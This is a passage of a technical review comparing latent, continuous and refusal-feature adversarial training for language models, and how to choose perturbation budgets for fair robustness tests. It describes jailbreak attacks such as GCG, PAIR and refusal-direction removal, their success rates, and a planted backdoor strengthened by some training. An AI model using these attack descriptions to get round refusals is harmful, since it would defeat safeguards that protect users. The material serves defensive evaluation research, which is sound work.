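Casper and colleagues trained models at several values of ε and saved several checkpoints from each run. They plotted each checkpoint's performance on ordinary data against its robustness, and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved. This is fairer than comparing two methods at one ε each, since a method can look more robust just because it was trained with a larger ε, which also lowered its performance on ordinary data. Perturbing hidden states usually gave better trade-offs than perturbing inputs or embeddings. The advantage was only about 1% in text classification, though, and they didn't test jailbreaks.

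Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with ε between 0.00125 and 0.3 times the average embedding magnitude. They also varied β, which controls how strongly the training separates the safe reply from the harmful one. Larger ε and smaller β made the model more robust but less useful. The results ranged from a highly robust but useless model to a less robust one that was slightly more capable than the original.

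Their appendix reports the opposite trend for ε. There, as ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss falls from 14.9 to almost 0, meaning the attack gets easier, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rises from 0 to 0.39. The appendix probably lists these values in the wrong order. Guessing would score about 0.25 on MMLU, so a model that scores 0 has most likely stopped giving usable answers, which one would expect after training with too large a budget.

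The budgets are also uncertain because the main text gives ε = 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, but the appendix lists 0.3 for the versions trained with ordinary conversations and, for those trained without them, 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-Mini. Phi-3-Mini originally answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests, compared with 90% after training at 0.05 and 65% after training at 0.3. The larger ε may have caused more refusals, but the two versions also used different losses, and Gemma still answered all 40 requests after training at 0.3.

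### A plateau beyond ε = 1

The 2026 personality-trait study varied its absolute L2 budget, ε, and found that the success rate of text attacks fell steadily as ε grew, though the gains were small beyond ε = 1. Its main results use ε = 6. By the earlier estimate of activation length in Qwen3-8B, ε = 1 is about 2% of the length of an ordinary activation and ε = 6 is about 12%.

One possible explanation is that the model has learned all it can from perturbations of this kind. But the optimiser's step size could produce the same plateau. Assogba and colleagues, who also trained with 16 PGD steps and a radius of 6, give a step size of 0.001. If each step changes an entry by at most that much, as a sign step does, then 16 steps can move a 4,096-entry activation by at most

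16 × 0.001 × √4,096 ≈ 1.02.

A budget of 6 per token would then never restrict the attack. If the personality-trait study used the same kind of step, its curve would flatten near ε = 1 regardless of what the model had learned. The calculation is different for plain gradient steps or a limit on the whole prompt. Reporting the length that the training perturbations reach would settle the question.

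Assogba and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made all four of their models safer but clearly reduced the usefulness of Llama 3.1 8B. A radius of 6 is largest relative to the activations in that model, at roughly 30%, so an excessive budget could explain the loss if the perturbations used the full radius. If they only reached a length of about 1, their relative size was closer to 5%, and something else would have to explain the loss.

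### What the theory implies about the radius

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why perturbing embeddings should protect against attacks on the input. They study a much simpler model, a linear transformer that sees N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker may change the last M examples, each by up to ρ. For a model trained on a simplified version of the objective with radius ε, they prove that

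risk ≤ O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1),

where the risk is the expected error under attack. The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

With the embedding matrix held fixed, a larger ε lowers the bound noticeably only once ε is comparable to σ_min. If σ_min is 1, the denominator is 1.0001 at ε = 0.1, 2 at ε = 1 and 17 at ε = 2. The theorem supports the claim that training on embeddings can protect against changed inputs. It doesn't show that the actual risk falls with every increase in ε, because it gives only an upper bound and the embedding matrix may change with ε.

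The theorem also doesn't show that a larger radius gives a better model. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, ε² appears inside a matrix inverse, so with a fixed embedding matrix the predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is useless, but no attack can change its answer, and its error stays constant, which the O(1) term allows.

Their experiments on real language models keep the radius ε at 0.05, so they don't test its predicted effect. They do test a second implication of the bound, that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. When they added a penalty on the spread of these values, Vicuna-7B's score on a usefulness test rose from 37% to 65%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 13% to 16%. However, they also cut the weight on the adversarial part of the objective from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain much of the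 recovered usefulness.

### Does resistance to hidden-state attacks predict resistance to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues compared the losses of their embedding attack and GCG on versions of Gemma trained with different settings. They found a correlation of 0.99 and conclude that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, can stand in for GCG. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four versions of Gemma. Both attacks also use gradients to make a chosen harmful reply more probable, so their results are likely to match each other more closely than they match those of an attack that rewords the request.

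Their results for other attacks support this concern. On Mistral-7B, training cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but cut PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On one version of Phi-3-Mini, GCG's success rate fell from 25% to 5% while PAIR's stayed at 40%. On Zephyr-7B, however, PAIR's fell from 87.5% to 10%, so training on embeddings can also protect against rewording.

Fu and Wang provide newer evidence from six models trained with the same method at ε = 0.05. The table shows attack success rates before and after training. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model, after correcting for answer length.

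| Model | GCG | PAIR | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85% → 13% | 64% → 8% | 77% → 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% → 7% | 56% → 12% | 91% → 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% → 24% | 24% → 13% | 87% → 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 3% | 42% → 5% | 86% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 21% | 46% → 15% | 91% → 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 42% → 18% | 21% → 4% | 64% → 42% |

Protection carried over to both text attacks on every model, but training at the same nominal ε reduced the preference rate by 14 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 75 on Mistral-7B. Mistral's resistance to PAIR may partly reflect worse answers, since a model that writes poor replies also gives fewer useful harmful ones.

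The personality-trait study also tested text attacks on Mistral-7B. After eight training steps, GCG succeeded on only 3% of requests, but PAIR still succeeded on 25%. Requests with no attack succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%. On Qwen3-8B, longer training brought nearly all the rates close to zero.

Transfer to text is somewhat surprising because the training budgets discussed here are mostly smaller than the typical distance between two prompts' activations. In late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that distance is 59% of an activation's length, while the budgets are mostly between 2% and 30%. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request can easily move the activation outside the region covered in training, so the protection carries over only if the model learns a defence that also works outside that region.

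In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) measured how prompts that had jailbroken three models moved the activations. Four kinds of text attack all moved them partly against the refusal direction, which points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation's component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working. A model that learns to refuse without relying on this component could therefore resist many text attacks, including ones that move the activation a long way.

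But training can tie refusals to superficial features of prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, and one trained on text attacks, often refused a request phrased as a command but answered it when it was phrased as a polite question. The training data consisted mostly of commands. Casper and colleagues found that some training configurations strengthened a backdoor, a hidden trigger they had planted in the model beforehand.

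### Removing a direction instead of choosing ε

Yu and colleagues use the refusal direction to avoid searching within a norm limit. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they replace an activation h with

h′ = h − (r·h)r + cr,

where r·h is the activation's component along r and c is the average component for harmless prompts. If the component is 12 for a harmful request and c is 2, the change has length 10. For another request with a component of 5, it has length 3. The size thus follows from the model's own activations, and the developer doesn't have to choose ε.

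In refusal feature adversarial training, the model learns to refuse harmful requests while this component is missing. To save computation, the training version leaves out the term cr and removes the component completely. Yu and colleagues remove it for a random subset of the training examples, and recompute the direction every four steps because it changes as the weights change. This takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per example, compared with 11 of each for continuous or latent adversarial training.

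The next table compares the methods under two text attacks and under removal of the refusal direction at every layer. The success rates are averages over three judges.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27% | 30% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | Continuous | 12% | 16% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent | 9% | 21% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal feature | 13% | 12% | 10% |
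| Mistral-7B | None | 64% | 70% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | Continuous | 20% | 46% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal feature | 17% | 22% | 21% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 61% | 38% | 93% |
| Gemma-7B | Continuous | 15% | 15% | 64% |
| Gemma-7B | Refusal feature | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The methods perform about equally well against GCG. Refusal feature training does better against PAIR, especially on Mistral-7B, and much better when the attack removes the refusal direction.

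Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but they compared the direction only with 99 random vectors of the same length. By the gradient estimate, the best of 99 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically has about 4% of the effect of an optimised one, so beating all 99 is weak evidence for this claim. Some GCG prompts still broke the trained Llama model by getting it to answer in Italian or in slang, possibly because the harmless prompts used to compute the direction were so different from these prompts.

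### Testing only at the training budget

A defence can work well at the ε used in training and fail at a slightly larger one. Suppose training at ε = 1 raises every prompt's critical budget to between 1.1 and 1.3. Then no attack with a budget of 1 succeeds, but an ideal attack with a budget of 1.3 always does.

The loss includes only perturbations that the inner attack finds within the training budget, so once the model reliably refuses under all of them, training does little to make it withstand larger ones. Xhonneux and colleagues also nearly switch off parts of the loss once those parts pass a threshold, to prevent the model from overdoing its refusals. This protects usefulness, but it may leave many prompts only just safe at the training budget.

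As a check, they attacked each trained model's embeddings at its own training ε and the original models' at 0.05. The trained models resisted better, but an unlimited attack broke every model. The critical budgets therefore lie somewhere above the training ε. These tests can't rank the trained models, because a model trained at 0.3 faced a much larger attack than one trained at 0.05.

A test attack can also differ from the training attack in kind as well as size. In Yu and colleagues' tests, continuous training cut GCG's success rate on Gemma-7B from 61% to 15%, but removing the refusal direction still worked on 64% of requests. With ordinary refusal training, the removal worked less often (44%) and GCG more often (55%). The removal acts at every layer and has no norm limit, while continuous training perturbs only the embeddings, so it's unclear whether the model failed because the perturbation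 was larger or because it was a kind the model hadn't been trained on.

Refusal feature training has the same advantage in the last column of the table, since the model was trained against almost exactly this attack. Yu and colleagues tested it on four kinds of text attack and on removal of the refusal feature, but not on PGD. Its low rates under removal therefore don't show how well it would resist an optimised perturbation in another direction.

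## Which budget makes a fair stress test?

A model can refuse every request at one budget and comply with most of them at a slightly larger one, so the choice of budget can strongly affect the result. Testers can set no limit, allow only activations that text could produce, cap the perturbation at a fixed fraction of the activation norm, or test a range of budgets. Testing a range is best for most purposes, but the tester must still make several choices that can change which model looks safer.

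### No limit

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can add a perturbation of any size to its activations. The budget in a test of such a model is the tester's own restriction, so the test may miss what real attackers will do.

An attack with no perturbation limit breaks protected and unprotected models alike, so it can't show whether a defence has helped. Schwinn and Geisler found this with circuit breakers. They recommend such attacks as a sanity check, but call them unrealistically strong for testing models whose weights are private.

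People who hold the weights also don't need to perturb activations, because they can fine-tune the model on harmful examples. What limits them then is the amount of training, which does differ between models. Jiang and colleagues counted the training steps until a model complied with 80% of harmful requests. Their three original models took 10, 17 and 25 steps on average, while the altered versions took five. (They checked every five steps, so five was the lowest possible result.)

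*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer could restore more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. This worked against every unlearning method that had left the model useful. For models with open weights, the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs is therefore more informative than the success rate of an unlimited attack.

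### Only states that text could produce

Most people can only send text to a model. A perturbation that puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce may expose a problem that these users could never cause.

Mishra and colleagues give an example of this gap by comparing steering with a simple attack that fixes the first word of the reply. Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed on 93% of harmful requests under that attack and 99% under steering. A version with latent adversarial training never failed under the simple attack, but failed on 91% of requests under steering. They conclude that testers should report the two kinds of vulnerability separately, which is sensible whatever the budget.

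The 91% may be too high, because any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this method on requests translated into rarely used languages. It gave a success rate of 96%, compared with 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the replies were. The 0% is also weak evidence of safety, since a model that resists one simple text attack may fail under another.

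In practice, a tester can't limit perturbations to states that prompts can produce, because nobody knows which states those are. A strict limit would also forbid almost every perturbation, since a perturbed state almost never exactly matches one produced by a prompt. A looser limit could allow any state close to that of a real prompt, but then someone has to decide how close, which amounts to choosing a budget.

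Casper and colleagues see the unreachable states as an advantage because developers can't search every prompt, and a perturbation can trigger a failure before anyone has found a prompt that does. Jiang and colleagues' altered Llama model had such a weakness. When they also attacked it with GCG, a text attack, it gave harmful answers to 13 of 25 requests, compared with 4 for the original. In the runs that reached the affirmative opening, the search took a median of 21 steps on the altered model and 166 on the original. They had trained this weakness into the model and ran the text attack on only one model family, so it's unclear how often vulnerability to perturbations and vulnerability to text attacks occur together in ordinary models.

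### A fixed fraction of the activation norm

Limiting the perturbation to a fixed fraction of the typical activation norm, say 6%, allows the same maximum rotation in every model, however large its activations are. Comparing the adversarial perturbation with a random one of the same size shows whether the attack needed a carefully chosen direction.

The control matters because random vectors sometimes work. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in a random direction could raise the probability of harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. If an optimised attack succeeds on 25% of requests and its random control on 20%, the optimisation contributed little, but the model has still done badly because random perturbations alone often make it comply. Testers should therefore report both rates, not just the five-point difference.

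The main weakness of this approach is that the fraction is arbitrary. Jiang and colleagues used 6% because they had trained their altered models to comply under a push of that size, and that reason does not apply to other models. Two models that differ clearly at 6% may look the same at 3% or 12%.

### A whole range of budgets

Testing many budgets avoids having to defend one of them. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed this for classifiers, replacing the result at one budget with a curve over all of them. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that choosing a single budget can heavily bias a comparison, and recommends curves as the standard tool. It also notes that their main drawback is that they take a lot of computation.

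In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 image classifiers that had defences against attacks. As the L2 budget changed, 17 of the 20 classifiers for small images moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten classifiers for larger images moved by at least two places. Some of this movement may mean little, because rankings are unstable at budgets where most models do about equally well or badly. Under L-infinity, only one pair of models swapped places solely at budgets above the benchmark's usual one.

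The ranking also depended on the norm. The small-image classifier that came first under L-infinity was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms. Plotting a curve over ε therefore avoids having to choose a single ε, but still requires choosing a norm.

The average critical budget is a natural choice for a tester who needs a single number. It equals the area under a plot of refusal rate against budget, because a prompt with a critical budget of 4 counts as refused from 0 to 4 and so contributes 4. Scionis and colleagues compute this area for each classifier and divide it by the area for an imaginary classifier that matches the best defence on every image.

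The average can hide differences that a curve shows. Suppose one model has critical budgets of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and another has 3 on both. The imaginary best model would have 3 and 5, averaging 4, so both real models, which average 3, score 75%. But the first model complies with one request at budgets of both 2 and 4, while the second complies with neither at 2 and both at 4. The score also depends on which models are compared, since adding a stronger defence can lower the other models' scores.

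Large perturbations also garble a language model's text, so some prompts may not produce a coherent harmful answer at any budget. Those prompts have no critical budget to average, but the median can still be computed as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the prompts.

### How the unit can decide the winner

The curve's horizontal axis also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, two models each have a critical budget that stays the same across prompts.

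| | Model A | Model B | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical activation norm | 20 | 100 | |
| Typical distance between two prompts | 10 | 20 | |
| Critical budget | 1.5 | 5 | B |
| Critical budget as a share of the norm | 7.5% | 5% | A |
| Critical budget as a share of the distance | 15% | 25% | B |

Model B is harder to break than model A in absolute terms and relative to natural variation, but A is harder to break relative to its activation norm. When a test uses a single budget, the unit can therefore decide which model passes. With a limit of 6% of the norm, the attacker can perturb A by up to 1.2 and B by up to 6, so A refuses and B complies. With a limit of 20% of the distance between prompts, the attacker can perturb A by up to 2 and B by up to 4, so A complies and B refuses.

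The two relative units give different results because a larger share of B's activation is the same for every prompt. This shared part makes up 98% of B's squared norm and 87.5% of A's, assuming that each prompt's deviation from the average activation is perpendicular to that average and to the other prompts' deviations.

The absolute comparison is the easiest to reject, because rescaling a model's activations changes its critical budgets but not its replies. It's harder to choose between the other two. The norm determines how far a perturbation can change the activation's direction, and each layer responds to that change. The distance between prompts seems more relevant if the tester is worried about what prompts could do, but it depends on which prompts the tester collects. If a set of very similar requests halved the measured distance, every critical budget would double as a share of it.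 Publishing the absolute budget, the norm and the distance lets readers calculate both shares and see whether the ranking of models depends on the unit.

### Can a single score combine damage and size?

Jiang and colleagues combine the damage done by a perturbation and its size in the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). For one prompt,

LVS = max(S − S′, 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + 0.0001).

S is a reward model's rating of how harmless the normal reply is, S′ is its rating of the reply under attack, and ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the perturbation over the whole prompt. The 0.0001 prevents division by a number close to zero. A higher score means a more vulnerable model, and the reported figure is the median over all prompts. If a perturbation of length 10 lowers the rating from 3 to 1, the score is 2 / log 11, or 0.83.

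The logarithm keeps a few very long perturbations from dominating the results, but it also stops the score from being damage per unit of perturbation. A drop of 1 at length 10 gives a score of 0.42, and a drop of 2 at length 100 gives 0.43. The scores are almost equal, although the second perturbation was ten times as long and did only twice the damage.

The score also depends on things unrelated to safety, such as the length of the prompt and the scale of the activations. If the activations and the perturbation were both ten times as large and the replies stayed the same, the score in the first example would fall from 0.83 to 0.43.

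Models that are already harmful score near zero because their harmlessness ratings can't fall much further. If a perturbation of length 10 lowers a rating from 0.5 to 0.3, the score is 0.08, a tenth of the score for the model whose rating fell from 3 to 1. Jiang and colleagues point this out and interpret the score alongside the model's behaviour without an attack.

The median can also hide failures on a minority of prompts. In a late layer of a Qwen model, the median score was zero although the judge rated 25% of the replies harmful. With 24 prompts, six can fail without moving the median away from zero. (The reward model may also have missed some harmful replies.)

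The next table compares the scores at the middle layer with the success rates of PGD at 6% of the activation norm.

| Model | LVS, original | LVS, altered | PGD, original | PGD, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.56 | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.71 | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 | 0.22 | 48% | 82% |

Both measures rank the altered version of each model as more vulnerable than the original, but the score is misleading for comparisons across model families. The original Qwen model has the lowest score in the table, although PGD succeeded on almost half of its prompts. The altered Qwen model and the original Gemma model have the same score, although PGD succeeded on 82% of prompts for the Qwen model and 3% for the Gemma model.

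The scores come from an L-infinity attack and the success rates from an L2 attack, so they needn't match closely, but such a large disagreement probably has other causes too. Large outliers in Qwen's activations would raise the L-infinity budget and lengthen the perturbation, which lowers the score. The original Qwen model also complied with some requests without any attack, so an attack had less harmlessness to remove. Jiang and colleagues advise against comparing scores between architectures. To compare architectures, a tester should report critical budgets and the norms needed to interpret them.

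### What a test report should contain

The table lists what readers need to interpret a result or repeat the test. The example compares one model before and after a defence.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the defence raises critical budgets |
| Norm | L2, with a separate limit for each token |
| Positions | Every prompt token except the first |
| Layer | One middle layer, chosen before the test |
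| Reference scale | Each version's median activation norm and median distance between prompts |
| Budgets | 1% to 32% of the norm, each about 1.4 times the previous one |
| Random control | Same length, tokens, layer and number of replies, with several random draws |
| Coherence check | Shares of harmful, harmless and degenerate replies at every budget |
| Harmless prompts | Share answered properly, with and without perturbation |
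| Attack effort | Steps, restarts, replies per prompt and total passes through the model |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals and a paired test |

The reference scale needs to be measured separately for each version, because a defence that only made the activations longer would raise the absolute critical budgets and so seem to work.

If the tester attacks ten layers and reports the one with the most successes, they should also run the random control on ten layers and report its best result, so that the attack and the control have the same number of chances.

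Running harmless prompts without a perturbation shows whether a defence works by refusing everything. Running them with a perturbation shows whether the model can still do ordinary tasks at that budget. The second test requires a perturbation that works on more than one prompt, such as a steering vector. Che and colleagues optimise all of their attacks to work on any prompt, because a perturbation made for one prompt could force a particular answer. This requirement makes the attack harder, so critical budgets will usually be larger than those from attacking each prompt separately.

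Attack effort, like the budget, can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two text attacks on the model Vicuna-7B, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that places it in a fictional scene. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scene on 32%. When they cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one and allowed the fictional scene five replies instead of one, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scene rose to 66%. The number of searches and the number of replies both changed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

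A fair test also samples as many replies per request from the unperturbed model as from the perturbed one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack. According to their strictest judge, the model gave no harmful replies when sampled once per request, but when sampled 100 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to half of the requests. From their own informal reading, they put the second figure at about 42%. If someone perturbed this model and sampled 100 replies per request, a 50% success rate might therefore have nothing to do with the perturbation.

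A paired test compares two conditions on the same prompts, and can detect a difference that separate confidence intervals miss. On Qwen2.5-7B, 16 of 60 requests succeeded under steering and 8 succeeded under a random push. The 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 17% to 39% and 7% to 24%. But Jiang and colleagues found that 8 requests succeeded only under steering and none succeeded only under the random push. If both pushes were equally effective, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

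### Matching the budget to the purpose

To compare defences, a tester mainly needs equal conditions. Every model should get the same prompts, judge and number of passes. The range of budgets should extend well above those used in training, because a defence may fail just beyond them. The ranking should also hold in both relative units before the tester concludes that one defence is better.

Scionis and colleagues describe a way to save computation when comparing defences. More attack effort can only lower a model's measured critical budgets. If a low-effort attack on a new defence finds smaller critical budgets than a high-effort attack on an old one, the tester can reject the new defence without running the high-effort attack on it. This conclusion holds only for the high-effort level tested, since a stronger attack might lower the old defence's critical budgets too.

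Before a developer releases a model's weights, an audit should cover everything an attacker could do with them. Jiang and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly harmful fine-tuning works, running limited attacks with random controls, and steering at a few middle layers. Budgets can rise until the model stops answering harmless prompts properly. There is no accepted pass mark, so the auditor needs a reference, such as the developer's previous model tested in the same way. If the new model's critical budgets are half those of the previous model, something in its training has probably weakened its refusals, even if it passes the same text-based tests.

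Estimating the risk from prompts is the hardest case because the attacker never chooses a perturbation. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, borrows the engineering principle of testing a system under more stress than it will meet in use. For example, a building may have to withstand five times its maximum expected load.

The principle is reasonable, but the factor doesn't apply to activations. Engineers can state the expected load and the test load in the same units, while nobody knows how far the most dangerous prompt would move a model's activations. Five times the natural variation is also far too much, because a perturbation that large could completely overwrite the request. For model A in the earlier example, the typical distance between prompts is 10, so the budget would be 50, or two and a half times the activation norm.

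A better approach is to check which activation attacks predict the success of text attacks. Che and colleagues did this with 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Perturbing embeddings or hidden states tended to recover more dangerous knowledge from the versions that were more vulnerable to text attacks. Adding results from attacks on activations and weights to those from text attacks improved predictions of how well the worst text attack would work, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

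The evidence was weaker in the other tests. Correlations fell against private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, and the clearest remaining ones came from removing weights and from fine-tuning on harmless text. The refusal tests covered only nine models and showed no clear correlation with single-message text attacks, although the results correlated well with a private multi-message attack. All of the models came from the same base model.

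A tester could use the same method to choose a budget. They would attack a set of models at several budgets, pick the budget whose success rates best predict those of known text attacks, and then check the prediction on text attacks not used to choose it. Nine models are too few for this, because one of several budgets is likely to fit well by chance.
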